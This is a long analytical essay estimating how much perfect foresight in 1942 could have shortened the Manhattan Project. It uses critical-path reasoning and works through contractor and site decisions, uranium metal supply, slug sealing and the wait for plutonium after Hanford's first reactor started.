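# How much perfect foresight could have shortened the Manhattan Project

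## The question, the actual timetable and the rules of the comparison

The Manhattan Project was the American-led programme that produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The United States Army took over the work from civilian scientists in the summer of 1942, and on 17 September it put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge. Groves and his contractors built factories for enriching uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, reactors for making plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, and a laboratory for designing the bomb at Los Alamos in New Mexico. On 16 July 1945, almost exactly 34 months after Groves took charge, the project's scientists exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity.

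How much earlier could the first bomb have been ready with perfect foresight? Foresight here means that an adviser in 1942 knew the correct answer to every question of physics, design and choice of method that the project would face. When Groves took over, nobody had yet run a reactor, and an official committee had estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. Even with foresight, workers would have had to build the plants, uranium would have had to spend time in a reactor, and chemists would have had to extract the plutonium.

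There is a good case that perfect foresight could have saved a lot of time. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's short official history, describes managers who froze the designs of their factories before the research was finished, skipped the pilot plants, and then spent months troubleshooting the full-sized ones. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government account he wrote as the war ended, the physicist Henry Smyth (1945) judged that a large percentage of the plutonium researchers' findings from 1943 and 1944 would never serve their original purpose. The researchers had looked into every possible cause of failure, however unlikely, because they could not tell which ones were real. An adviser who could tell would have spared them most of that work.

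Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) puts the scientific work at 8 per cent of the project's cost, compared with 60 per cent for Oak Ridge and 20 per cent for Hanford. About two thirds of all the money went on construction. Ord distinguishes "insight", where a talented person can make sudden progress, from "grind", where progress comes steadily from money and large numbers of less skilled workers. Foresight supplies the insight but does not reduce the grind.

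Neither argument settles the matter, because neither is about time. Most of the superfluous research went on during construction, so dropping it would have freed physicists but not necessarily finished the project sooner. And a question that costs almost nothing to answer can delay a very expensive plant if the builders need the answer before they can start.

Informed people have also disagreed. In Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, a novelist who had once worked for the physicist Edward Teller recalls Teller's opinion that Groves made one bad choice of enrichment method in 1942, and that it delayed the end of the war by about a year. That is a remark over lunch, retold much later, but Teller had been there. The historian Alex Wellerstein gives a fact that is hard to square with much wasted time: according to Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, the three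 years from 1942 to 1945 are still the world record for any nuclear weapons programme. Every later programme began with the knowledge that a bomb was possible. (None of them, admittedly, had American industry on a war footing behind it.)

The project's own forecasts hint at where time might have been saved. In July 1941 a British committee thought a bomb could be ready in about two years. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research office, told President Roosevelt that one was possible in 1944 if matters were expedited. By December 1942 Bush was promising bombs in the first half of 1945 and warning that an earlier delivery was unlikely. The expected date had slipped by about a year in nine months. After that it hardly moved. Trinity came sixteen days after the end of the period Bush had named, although Wellerstein notes that Bush had expected six bombs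 by then, and the project had barely managed three by that summer. If there was time to save, most of it probably lay either in the months before December 1942, when the project's leaders were still deciding what to do, or in the December schedule itself, as an allowance for things nobody knew yet.

### Fission and the two bomb materials

An atom's nucleus consists of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines which chemical element the atom is. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes.

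When a neutron hits the nucleus of certain very heavy isotopes, the nucleus breaks into two roughly equal pieces, a process called fission. Fission releases a great deal of energy and usually two new neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus. If enough of them do, the reaction keeps itself going and is called a chain reaction. Reactor operators hold the chain reaction at a steady level, while in a bomb it multiplies until the material blows itself apart.

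More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. The isotope that can, uranium-235, makes up only 0.7 per cent. A bomb therefore needs highly enriched uranium, in which the share of uranium-235 is much higher than in nature. Wellerstein gives an average of 84 per cent for Oak Ridge's final product. The two isotopes can't be separated chemically because they behave identically in chemical reactions. They differ by three neutrons, a little over one per cent of their mass, and every separation method has to repeat or greatly amplify some tiny effect of that difference. Gosling reports that in 1940 a single laboratory instrument would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235. The factories at Oak Ridge were so large because they had to work vastly faster than that.

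Uranium-238 turned out to be useful too, as the raw material for plutonium. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays within days into neptunium and then into plutonium-239. Plutonium fissions even more readily than uranium-235. Because it is a different element from uranium, the two can be separated chemically, though the radioactivity makes the work dangerous. Making plutonium this way requires an immense supply of neutrons, and therefore a reactor.

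The reactors of the 1940s, then called piles, were large blocks of graphite with uranium spaced through them. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them much more likely to split uranium-235, so the chain reaction could run on natural uranium. Meanwhile, the uranium-238 absorbed the spare neutrons and turned into plutonium. A production reactor is one for making plutonium in quantity.

How much plutonium a reactor makes depends on its power. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), a study of whether Germany could have built a bomb during the war, gives a rate of about three quarters of a gram a day for each megawatt. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's group started up in Chicago in December 1942, never ran above 200 watts in its first weeks. Smyth calculated that at that power it would need at least 70,000 years to make the plutonium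 for one bomb. Each of the three Hanford reactors had a nominal power of 250 megawatts, over a million times more.

The fuel at Hanford came in slugs, short uranium cylinders sealed in aluminium. Each slug had to stay in the running reactor long enough to build up a useful amount of plutonium (its irradiation time), then lie under water or in storage for several weeks while the most intense radioactivity died away (its cooling time). It then went to the separation plant, a shielded chemical works where operators extracted the plutonium by remote control. An adviser who knows the physics can say how long each wait should be, but nobody can skip either one.

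The core of a bomb is its plutonium or enriched uranium. To explode, the core must very suddenly reach a state in which the chain reaction runs away. With enriched uranium, designers could do this by firing one piece at another down a gun barrel. Plutonium from a reactor required a harder method, implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of the metal squeeze it inwards.

### Critical path and float

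In any large project, some steps have to wait for others, and some can be done at the same time. The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that takes the most time, and it sets the earliest possible finishing date. A step outside the critical path can slip by a certain amount, called its float, without delaying the finish.

Take a brewery that wants a new bottling line. It needs 2 months to draw up plans for a hall and 10 months to build it. At the same time its engineers need 5 months of trials to settle the design of the bottling machine and 4 months to make one. When the hall and the machine are both ready, installation takes another 2 months. The hall is ready after 12 months and the machine after 9, so the whole job takes

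max(12, 9) + 2 = 14 months.

The hall is on the critical path, and the machine has 3 months of float. Now suppose somebody gives the brewery some of the answers at the start.

| What the brewery knows at the start | Hall ready (months) | Machine ready (months) | Finish (months) | Saving (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| The right machine design | 12 | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| The right plans for the hall | 10 | 9 | 12 | 2 |
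| That a small hall, 5 months' building work, will do | 7 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| That a small hall will do, and the right machine design | 7 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

Knowing the machine design spares the engineers five months of trials but does not bring the finish forward on its own. Knowing that a small hall will do takes five months off the building work but only three off the finish, because beyond that the machine holds up the project. Knowing both saves five months, two more than knowing about the hall alone. So we cannot estimate the time saved by each answer to the Manhattan Project's unknowns separately and add up the results, because each saving depends on which other answers are known.

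A plutonium bomb has the same structure as the bottling line. The material comes from Hanford and the design from Los Alamos, and neither is any use without the other. But the project as a whole has a further feature that the brewery lacks. Ord draws its prerequisites as a diagram in which some steps are all necessary, while others are alternatives and any one of them will do. The uranium bomb and the plutonium bomb are alternatives. If U is the time that the uranium route takes and P the time that the plutonium route takes, each including its own bomb design, then the first bomb is ready after

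T = min(U, P).

An answer that speeds up the slower route therefore brings the first bomb forward only if that route overtakes the other.

The two routes finished at nearly the same time, with the uranium bomb falling on Hiroshima three days before the plutonium bomb fell on Nagasaki. Ord thinks this was partly coincidence and partly good management, since Groves had the money to put more into whichever route seemed to be falling behind. To the extent that this is right, the actual durations are a slightly unreliable guide, because how long each route took depended partly on how the other was doing. With good news about one route, Groves might have spent his money differently.

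### The actual timetable

Most of the dates below come from Gosling's history. The last column gives the number of months since 1 September 1942, rounded to the nearest half month where the day is known.

| Date | Event | Months from 1 September 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 1942 | The Army forms the Manhattan Engineer District | −0.5 |
| 17 September 1942 | Groves takes charge | 0.5 |
| 2 December 1942 | First chain reaction, in Chicago | 3 |
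| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt approves the full-scale plants | 4 |
| March 1943 | Construction begins at Hanford, starting with a camp for the workers | 6 |
| April 1943 | Bomb design work begins at Los Alamos | 7 |
| 27 August 1943 | Builders break ground for the first production reactor | 12 |
| 17 July 1944 | Los Alamos gives up the gun method for plutonium | 22.5 |
| 26–27 September 1944 | The first production reactor starts up | 25 |
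| 25 December 1944 | Operators discharge the first irradiated slugs | 28 |
| 2 February 1945 | The first Hanford plutonium reaches Los Alamos | 29 |
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity | 34.5 |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 35 |

On the plutonium route, it took twelve months to break ground for the first production reactor, another thirteen to start it, and about nine and a half more to reach Trinity. These stages do not divide neatly into research, construction and waiting, so foresight would not necessarily have saved the whole first twelve months. During that time the Army also bought half a million acres of land, hired thousands of people and built housing for them, none of which depended on physics.

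Ignorance also caused some of the delays during the building months. In the summer of 1943 DuPont, the chemical company in charge of Hanford, stopped work on the separation plants because it was short of labourers and had no final drawings. Foresight would have supplied the drawings but not the labourers. The first electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium at Oak Ridge had a similar mix of problems when they started up in late 1943. Dirt in the cooling oil shorted out their magnets, which a better design could have prevented, but welds also failed and new operators made mistakes. A sensible rule is to count a delay as time spent finding things out only if the same workers, with the same tools, would have avoided it had they known the correct answer.

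The table also leaves out most of the history of the bomb. Ord counts six and a half years from the discovery of fission in December 1938 to a working weapon: half a year without serious government involvement, three years with a little, and three with a lot. Popp and colleagues think that a well-organised and well-funded programme could have done the work before mid-1942 much faster. They point out that the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls apparently took only a few days in the spring of 1940 to write their memorandum showing that a bomb was feasible. They may well be right, but this doesn't affect the answer here, because the adviser in our question doesn't arrive until 1942.

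### Starting dates and end point

The adviser's arrival date in 1942 matters, and both 1 January and 1 September are reasonable choices. On 1 January the United States had been at war for less than a month. Roosevelt did not approve the report on which the programme rested until 19 January, the Army had no part in the work, and, according to Smyth, the country had only a few grams of good uranium metal. By 1 September the Army had formed its district, Groves was about to arrive, and purified uranium oxide was being delivered by the ton. Trinity took place 42.5 months after the January date and 34.5 months after the September one.

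Using both dates shows how much time an adviser could save by starting eight months earlier. Smyth writes that most of the physicists involved already believed at the beginning of 1942 that a pile would probably work, and he has little doubt that building one immediately would have been the quickest way to plutonium. They had to wait nearly nine months for enough uranium and graphite. An adviser starting in January would gain little over one starting in September if materials were the only obstacle in that period, but could gain most of the eight months if the obstacle was indecision.

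The end point is the first core ready to detonate: enough plutonium or enriched uranium for one bomb, in its finished shape, with a mechanism to set it off. The best firm date for the historical first core is 16 July 1945, the day of the Trinity test. People who already knew that the bomb would work could have skipped the test, but using its date adds only a small error compared with 34 months, because plutonium had begun to reach Los Alamos in quantity only in May and the planners had originally set the test for 4 July. The date of the Hiroshima attack would be a poor choice because it also depended on aircraft, crews, weather and an order from Washington.

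This end point favors foresight in one respect, because a single early core is easier to produce than several. The military expected to need more than one bomb, and Groves built plants that could produce a series of them.

One can state the result as a number of months saved or as a speed-up ratio, which is the actual duration divided by the duration with foresight. The ratio depends on the starting date. Suppose, for illustration, that foresight had brought the first core forward by a year. The ratio would be 34.5 ÷ 22.5, or about 1.5, counting from September 1942, and 42.5 ÷ 30.5, or about 1.4, counting from January 1942.

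### Three versions of foresight

What the adviser can achieve also depends on whether people act on the answers. In *answers only*, the adviser has all the answers but no other advantage, and must persuade officials, companies and scientists as anyone with an idea would. In *answers believed*, those people act on the answers at once, with the money, workers and deliveries the project historically had. *Answers with priority* also gives the adviser's chosen plant first call on labour and materials.

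All three assume the same industrial firms, workforce and wartime shortages as in 1942. The adviser may know of a better instrument or alloy, but somebody has to make it with the machine tools of the time. Even in the answers with priority, the country has no more copper or welders than it had, and the chosen plant only gets them first.

The gap between answers only and answers believed comes from testing. Suppose that only one of four candidate methods works and that each takes three months to test. A team that tries them one after another in random order will need two and a half trials on average, or seven and a half months. If an adviser names the right method but the team doesn't trust the adviser, it will still test that method, which takes three months. If it does trust the adviser, it needs no time at all. A rich team in a hurry could run all four trials at once and find the right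 method in three months without help, so an adviser it didn't trust would save it only the cost of the other three trials. The Manhattan Project often worked this way. In May 1942 its scientific leaders could not choose among four methods of producing bomb material and recommended pursuing all four. When the project ran trials in parallel like this, answers it didn't trust would have saved it a great deal of money and rather less time.

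History offers a fair test of supplying only the answers. By July 1941 the British committee code-named MAUD had correctly concluded that a bomb made of uranium-235 would work. The British sent its report to Washington. According to Ord, Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists, and the physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. A draft did reach Bush by another channel in mid-July. Bush was looking for this sort of evidence and began work on it immediately, but he also set up a committee of American scientists, partly to verify the British results. The committee reported in November, and Roosevelt's note of approval came back in January 1942, six months after Bush first saw the draft.

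This was not simply the officials' fault, because the MAUD report was wrong about a good deal else. It dismissed plutonium and every method of enriching uranium except one, and it put the cost of an enrichment plant at about a fortieth of what the Americans eventually spent. A reader in 1941 could tell the sound parts from the unsound ones only by checking them. An adviser with perfect foresight would at first have looked no different from the MAUD committee, a source of confident claims of unknown quality. Such an adviser could have earned trust by predicting results that a physicist could measure on a bench in a week, but nobody could have confirmed a prediction about a reactor at full power without building one.

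By early 1945 the scientists at Los Alamos were so sure of the gun method that they saw no need to test the uranium bomb before its use in combat. They had no such confidence in implosion, so they prepared the Trinity test. Correct answers about implosion would have removed that test from the schedule if the scientists had believed them. Otherwise they would almost certainly have kept it, since few people would have risked the first plutonium core on a stranger's word.

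The further step to answers with priority matters because the project never had everything it wanted, even with a very high rating for scarce materials from September 1942 onwards. The magnets at Oak Ridge needed so much copper that the Army borrowed nearly 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. Labour was short at both Hanford and Oak Ridge. Some of the extra workers could have come from the rest of the war effort, though Wellerstein cites an estimate that in 1943 the project was already using over half of all Army construction labour. The more obvious source was the project itself. Popp and colleagues give peak construction forces at Oak Ridge of about 20,000 for the electromagnetic plant and 19,600 for the gaseous diffusion plant, which enriched uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. An adviser who knew that plutonium alone would be enough could have sent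 many of those workers to Hanford.

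## Decisions, pilot plants and materials before construction

Builders arrived at Hanford in March 1943, six months after Groves took charge. By then the project's leaders had picked a contractor, a site and a type of reactor, and Fermi's group had run one very small reactor in Chicago. Foresight would have removed the time spent finding out what to do (search time), but little of the time spent obtaining pure materials in quantity (supply time).

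Search and supply overlapped, and much of the supply work continued long after March because slugs were not needed until there was a reactor to load them into. An item matters here only if work at Hanford had to wait for it.

### Methods and contractor

In the first half of 1942, the project was pursuing several methods in parallel. According to Gosling, Harold Urey's group at Columbia University worked on gaseous diffusion and centrifuges, Ernest Lawrence in Berkeley on electromagnetic separation, and Arthur Compton's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago on plutonium. An adviser could have named a sufficient route on the first day. But Compton's physicists were short of uranium and graphite, and stopping Urey's and Lawrence's work would not have eased that shortage. The plutonium route also lacked a commitment to a full-scale plant, which came only at the end of December.

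The project also lacked a company to build the plutonium plants. In the summer of 1942 the Army chose Stone & Webster, an engineering firm, to oversee construction for the whole project. By October the work was clearly too scattered and complicated for a single company, and on 31 October Groves approached DuPont about the plutonium plants. DuPont's executives protested that they knew no physics. Their engineers visited Chicago on 4 November, and on 10 November Groves put his case to the company's executive committee. DuPont took the job for a fee of one dollar, with no patent rights and with government protection against losses, although, as Smyth notes, it already had about as much war work as it could handle.

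Hanford did wait for a contractor, since the contractor had to help choose the site and design the plant. An adviser who knew on 1 September what the plant would look like could have sent the Army to DuPont then, two months before it actually went. Persuading DuPont took only a couple of weeks, and its doubts were largely about unknown hazards, which the adviser's answers would have settled if DuPont had believed them.

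### The first chain reaction

Groves approached DuPont a month before anyone had shown that a chain reaction would work, but the other large decisions came afterwards. Smyth reports that only two things were firmly settled at the start of January 1943: the scientists would move the Chicago pile to a site outside the city, and DuPont would build a small plutonium plant in Tennessee. The scale of the main plant was still undecided, and the policy committee set it partly on the advice of a reviewing committee that had visited Chicago in December. The search for a site began on 18 December, sixteen days after the pile first ran. Work on Hanford therefore did wait for the chain reaction, or at least for the confidence it brought.

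A wait for materials had, in turn, delayed the pile. It contained over 350 tonnes of graphite and about 5.6 tonnes of uranium metal, with uranium oxide making up the rest of the fuel. Earlier in 1942 Fermi's group had built smaller piles, which could not sustain a chain reaction but let the physicists measure how neutrons multiplied and predict what a bigger pile would do. The results were encouraging enough that the December experiment mostly confirmed what they already expected.

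If officials had believed the adviser's answers, they could have treated the Chicago pile as unnecessary and committed to a plant in September. In the answers-only version, they would have insisted on the pile because it was the cheapest decisive test of the adviser's most important claim. Hanford would therefore have gained very little time before December 1942.

### The site and the coolant

The Army already had a site in Tennessee and at first planned to build the plutonium plant there. At the end of 1942 Groves decided that the site was not isolated enough, because Knoxville was only 20 miles away and a large pile might conceivably spread radioactive material over the surrounding country. But Eugene Wigner, who led the theoretical group in Chicago, thought that reactors could safely be built on the Potomac near Washington.

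An Army officer and two DuPont engineers inspected possible sites in the last two weeks of December. Groves approved Hanford on 16 January 1943, and the Secretary of War authorised the purchase on 8 February. A federal judge granted possession on 23 February, and the Army acquired the first tract on 10 March, 82 days after the survey began. The first 52 days were mostly spent searching for a site. The last 30, after the Secretary's authorisation, were spent on legal and administrative work, which foresight would not have shortened.

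An adviser who knew that the wartime reactors would run without a serious accident might even have recommended Tennessee. That would have avoided buying a new site, but officials would have had to risk a city's safety on the adviser's word, and Tennessee's spare electricity was meant for the enrichment plants. Hanford is the safer assumption because it had a power line across it and a large supply of clean, cold river water.

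If bringing in DuPont took two weeks and acquiring the land took 30 days, an adviser who arrived on 1 September 1942, and whom everybody believed, could have had builders at Hanford by the middle of October, about five months early. An adviser who arrived on 1 January would have had to wait for the Second War Powers Act, under which the judge acted, because Congress did not pass it until March 1942. Builders might then have arrived in late April or May, ten or eleven months early. Both figures are upper limits on the time these decisions could have saved, because the builders could have put up barracks but could not have built the reactors until they had drawings.

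The drawings depended on the choice of coolant, which keeps a production reactor from being ruined by its own heat at full power. Smyth lists helium, water and molten bismuth as the candidates for a graphite reactor in late 1942. In November the Metallurgical Laboratory preferred helium, and its engineers had drawn up preliminary plans. Wigner's group had favoured water almost from the beginning and issued a report on a water-cooled plant on 9 January 1943. DuPont first accepted helium but changed to water after further study. High-pressure helium might leak and carry radioactive impurities with it, large blowers would be hard to get quickly, and a helium-cooled reactor would be awkward to load and would produce less power per kilogram of uranium.

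The change of coolant did not affect the land purchase, because Hanford suited either one. It wasted perhaps two or three months of the design work done since November. That loss would have delayed the groundbreaking in August 1943 if the reactor drawings were holding it up, but not if the camp and the shortage of workers were, because the designers would then have had time to spare.

### X-10, the pilot reactor

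DuPont also built a pilot plant at Oak Ridge, with a reactor called X-10 and a small separation plant. In a cautious peacetime programme, engineers would have run it for a year or two before designing the full-sized plants. If DuPont had designed the Hanford plants that way, foresight could have saved a great deal of time by making the pilot plant unnecessary.

DuPont's and the government's accounts disagree about how much the Tennessee pilot plant guided Hanford's design. *The Metal Fabrication Program* (1945), DuPont's history of its work on slugs, states that data from the plant were to determine the design "to a very large degree". Smyth writes that the Hanford reactors had to be designed, built and run without major guidance from it. The dates support Smyth, since the Tennessee reactor, X-10, first ran on 4 November 1943, ten weeks after builders broke ground for the first production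 reactor. DuPont's sentence probably describes the plan as of early 1943. The company had a practical reason to stress that plan, because it explains why the first slugs all went to Tennessee. Smyth adds that even the separation plants, the main reason for having a pilot plant, were far along in design and procurement before its results came in.

The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* (1943) shows how little DuPont had to work from. The plant was to make about a pound of plutonium a day, but by September 1943 all the laboratories together had made about four-millionths of a pound.

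Removing X-10 would therefore not have brought the Hanford reactors forward directly. It might have helped indirectly, because X-10 had priority for scarce metal and for the people who were learning to make slugs. But an adviser's answers could not have replaced everything X-10 did. Most of Hanford's operators trained at Oak Ridge, and they would have needed practice at remote handling even if an adviser had given them the correct procedure. X-10 also supplied small samples of plutonium, which, in Smyth's judgement, put research on the metal many months ahead. An adviser could have supplied the results of that research, but the metalworkers would still have needed samples to practise on.

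### Graphite

A reactor running on natural uranium has few neutrons to spare. Smyth explains that uranium-238 absorbs them so readily that the designers worked mainly on keeping the chain reaction going. Small impurities in the graphite or uranium could absorb enough neutrons to stop the reaction.

American manufacturers made hundreds of tons of graphite a year, so the early difficulty was quality. Ordinary graphite contained traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Scientists at the National Bureau of Standards traced the boron to the manufacturers' coke, and two companies switched to a purer coke and altered some production steps. The new graphite absorbed 20 per cent fewer neutrons. This was plainly search time, because an adviser could have given the answer in a sentence in January 1942. Having it then might have brought the Chicago pile forward if uranium had been available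 too.

Each Hanford reactor needed about four times as much graphite as the Chicago pile. The Manhattan District (1946), in the Army's official history of the plant, describes the graphite block in each reactor as about 36 feet wide, 36 feet high and 26 feet long. A block of that size weighs around 1,500 tonnes. But according to the Nuclear Museum, work on the first Hanford pile itself began only in February 1944, starting with the base and the shield. Suppliers therefore had more than a year after the Chicago experiment to make the graphite, so it was probably not on the critical path.

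### How soon there was enough uranium metal

Uranium was harder to get than graphite. The project had only a few grams of good uranium metal at the beginning of 1942. By December the Chicago pile contained 5.6 tonnes, probably most of the good metal in the country. The X-10 reactor took about 100 tonnes.

According to the Manhattan District, each Hanford reactor held about 70,000 slugs. Based on its dimensions, each slug contained about 3.6 kilograms of uranium, so a full load was about 250 tonnes. In the spring of 1944, DuPont was planning to have 50,000 slugs, or about 180 tonnes, ready for the first reactor. One production reactor therefore needed 32 to 45 times as much metal as the Chicago pile.

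The best running record of the metal supply is the tonnage pressed into rods. Refiners cast the metal into short bars, DuPont's subcontractors in Columbus and Detroit pressed the bars into rods, and machinists cut the rods into slugs. The subcontractors had to schedule their work around deliveries, so the tonnage they pressed is a fair guide to how much metal was available. DuPont recorded the Hanford metal as finished rod, so the table converts it back to cast metal at the contract's average yield of 90 per cent. The table leaves out a few small experimental lots.

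| Period | Cast metal pressed (tonnes) | Average per month (tonnes) | Running total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March to 21 August 1943, mostly for X-10 | 230 | 49 | 230 |
| 21 August to 27 September 1943 | 104 | 86 | 334 |
| 27 September 1943 to 22 January 1944 | 295 | 77 | 629 |
| 22 January to 20 August 1944 | 731 | 105 | 1,360 |

Not all of this metal ended up in a reactor. In August 1943 only about 62.5 per cent of the cast metal became finished slugs, and the rest was scrap. Filling one reactor on the first pass therefore took

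180 ÷ 0.625 = 288 tonnes of cast metal for the planned load, or

250 ÷ 0.625 = 400 tonnes for the full one.

The metal pressed for Hanford, starting on 21 August 1943, totalled 288 tonnes by about 9 December 1943 and 400 tonnes by late January 1944. If X-10 had never existed and all the metal had gone to Hanford, Hanford would have had those amounts by about 11 September and 23 October 1943. Machining and sealing the last slugs would have taken perhaps another month, so with the actual metal supply, one production reactor could have been full between mid-October and late November 1943 at the earliest.

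These dates are rough. Refiners could recast solid scrap and machinists learned to waste less, which would make the dates earlier. Defects would make them later. In early 1944 DuPont found that much of the rod for Hanford had cracks and holes inside, partly because of traces of iron in the castings, and it took until May to bring the problem under control. But only very large errors would change the conclusion. Gosling records that Fermi put the first slug into the first Hanford reactor on 13 September 1944, more than seven months after even the latest of the four dates, late January 1944. The metal supply had enough slack that X-10's use of it did not delay the actual schedule.

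But if foresight had brought the reactor itself forward to, say, December 1943, the 230 tonnes pressed before any was pressed for Hanford would have mattered a good deal.

### Whether foresight could have raised the supply

In late 1940 a Belgian mining company shipped over 1,100 tonnes of exceptionally rich uranium ore from the Congo to New York, where it was still stored in steel drums on Staten Island in the summer of 1942. The ore was 65 per cent oxide and contained about 630 tonnes of uranium, more than enough for one production reactor even after allowing for scrap.

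The project lacked the means to turn ore into pure oxide and oxide into pure metal. It solved the first problem quickly. On 17 April 1942 Compton and two colleagues asked Mallinckrodt, a chemical company in St Louis, to purify uranium by a method that a French chemist had demonstrated in the laboratory about a century before. Mallinckrodt counts this as the first commercial use of the method. Its pilot plant had a first product within a month, and by July the company was delivering a ton of oxide a day. An adviser who arrived in January could have made the request three and a half months earlier, but September would have been too late to speed up this step.

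Metal took longer, and much of the delay was due to ignorance. Payne's doctoral thesis on the work at Iowa State College in Ames calls this period "The Raw Materials Crisis in 1942." Before the war Westinghouse made the only commercial uranium metal, in tiny amounts. Frank Foote, a metallurgist from the Chicago laboratory, recalled in a Voices of the Manhattan Project interview held by the Nuclear Museum that Westinghouse had set up its complicated process because of a mistaken measurement of uranium's melting point. Foote also went to help Metal Hydrides, a small company that had published a way of making uranium powder. When the project needed metal, people found the owner's work in the literature and, Foote said, "the whole project descended upon him."

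Metal Hydrides Inc.'s *The Production of Uranium Metal by Metal Hydrides Incorporated* credits the company with most of the metal in the Chicago pile. But its early product contained too much boron for a reactor, and removing the source of the boron took some months. The lasting solution came from Ames, where the chemist Wayne Keller made a 20-gram button of very pure uranium on 3 August 1942, using a reaction that chemists at the University of New Hampshire had worked out in 1926. By September the Ames group was casting bars of about five kilograms. The first large plant to use the process opened at Niagara Falls in April 1943, and Mallinckrodt opened another in July.

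The solution to the metal problem had existed for sixteen years. An adviser who pointed to it in January 1942 could have saved up to seven months, and metal for one reactor load might have been ready in the spring of 1943. An adviser who arrived in September, a month after Keller's experiment, would have saved a few weeks at most. This is one of the clearest cases in which the starting date matters.

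Plant capacity was the remaining limit. A ton of oxide a day, six days a week, contains about 21 tonnes of uranium a month, so accumulating the 400 tonnes of cast metal for a full load would take 19 months. The project built more plants to shorten this. DuPont began making pure oxide in New Jersey in June 1943, and another company began in August. Metal production also had to wait for equipment to make the intermediate chemical between oxide and metal, and the first full-scale plant for it started up only in February 1943. Going from Keller's button to factory production took eight months, most of which seems to have been spent waiting for supplies.

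But knowledge could also have increased capacity. Mallinckrodt's engineers raised the output of their oxide plant from the 47 tonnes a month it was designed for to about 150, partly by improving the process while running it. An adviser could have given them those improvements at the start. The first refinery would still have had to be built, but it might have produced two or three times as much.

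### Sealing the slugs

Once DuPont had the uranium metal, it still had to seal the slugs in aluminium cans. Uranium reacts quickly with water, and the product takes up more room than the metal. One badly sealed slug could therefore swell, block the cooling water in its tube and force operators to shut down the whole reactor, as the Nuclear Museum's *Exploring the Reactor* explains. A reactor held tens of thousands of slugs, so even a very low failure rate would have been intolerable.

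The Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) began sealing the X-10 slugs on 14 June 1943, and for some time its engineers believed that about 97 per cent of the seals were tight. When the testers adopted a more severe test, about half the slugs leaked. DuPont blames the lack of a clear specification, because nobody knew what a slug would have to withstand in a running reactor. The engineers had also stopped working on the welding problem because they thought they had solved it.

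The Hanford slugs were harder to make. Each can needed a layer of metal bonding it to the uranium inside, so that heat would pass efficiently into the water. In September 1943 DuPont and the Metallurgical Laboratory were preparing equipment for three different methods. They chose a design in the autumn, dropped it in January 1944 and started on another. In mid-April fewer than one in five of the new slugs passed inspection. A review later that month concluded that no method would yield 50,000 acceptable slugs by 1 July unless the inspectors lowered their standards, which rested almost entirely on theory.

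On 2 May DuPont ordered 48,000 slugs without the bond as a fallback, and had them made at outside factories so the work at Hanford could continue undisturbed. By the end of July the Hanford team had overcome the main difficulties, and DuPont stopped the fallback order after about 37,000 slugs.

Loading began on 13 September, so the margin was about seven weeks. If the reactor had been ready on 1 July, the date for which the planners wanted the slugs, either sealing would have delayed it or DuPont would have loaded slugs it didn't trust. If sealing had failed completely, the greater danger would have been to plutonium output over the following months, not to the start. The reactor could probably still have started, because the fallback slugs came to about three quarters of the planned load. But they would have carried heat less well, so operators might have had to run the reactor at lower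 power, and a run of leaks could have stopped it repeatedly.

Sealing was therefore much closer to the critical path than the metal supply. Foresight about the reactor alone would have gained about seven weeks, after which the shortage of good slugs would have prevented any further gain. An adviser who also supplied the right sealing method would have eliminated nearly a year of trials, from the autumn of 1943 to the following July, but the slugs would still have had to be produced. At Alcoa's best monthly rate for the simpler X-10 slugs, about 1,260 a day, sealing 50,000 slugs would take 40 working days and sealing 70,000 would take 56. The factories also needed special welding machines and more precisely made cans than any manufacturer had produced commercially. The supplier of the first 25,000 production cans for Hanford did not finish delivering them until June 1944.

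## From reactor start-up to a plutonium core

A newly loaded production reactor contains no plutonium. Operators started B Reactor, the first of the three at Hanford, on 26 September 1944. Los Alamos did not have enough plutonium for a core until 30 May 1945, 246 days later. Those eight months are almost a quarter of the time between Groves's appointment and Trinity.

The May date comes from *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (Wellerstein, 2025), which reconstructs how much bomb material the project had at any time. Censors had blanked out the graph of Hanford's output in the Army's official history. Wellerstein found two blurred copies of it in a Hanford database, measured the curves pixel by pixel, and compared them with a graph of what Los Alamos received each week. Los Alamos had 1.1 kilograms of plutonium on 2 May and 6.4 kilograms on 30 May, enough for one core, which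 took about 6.2 kilograms.

### How fast a reactor makes plutonium

At the rate that Popp and colleagues give, three quarters of a gram a day for each megawatt, a reactor running at 250 megawatts makes

250 × 0.75 = 188 grams a day.

It would make 6.2 kilograms in 6,200 ÷ 188 = 33 days, and three such reactors would need only 11 days.

The Manhattan District gives a higher rate for Hanford, 0.91 grams ready for delivery per megawatt-day (one megawatt for one day), which shortens these times to 27 and 9 days. Smyth equates a gram a day with 500 to 1,500 kilowatts, a range that includes both rates. The calculations below use 0.91 because it comes from the plant's operating history.

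Either way, the reactors could make enough plutonium for a core in about a month, but the project waited eight months for one. Those eight months went roughly as follows.

| Stage | Approximate dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon trouble, and adding fuel to overcome it | 26 September to 31 October 1944 | 35 |
| Running B Reactor below full power | 31 October to 4 February 1945 | 96 |
| Running at full power until one core's worth had left the reactors | 4 February to 27 March | 51 |
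| Cooling | 27 March to 1 May | 35 |
| Separation | 1 May to 21 May | 20 |
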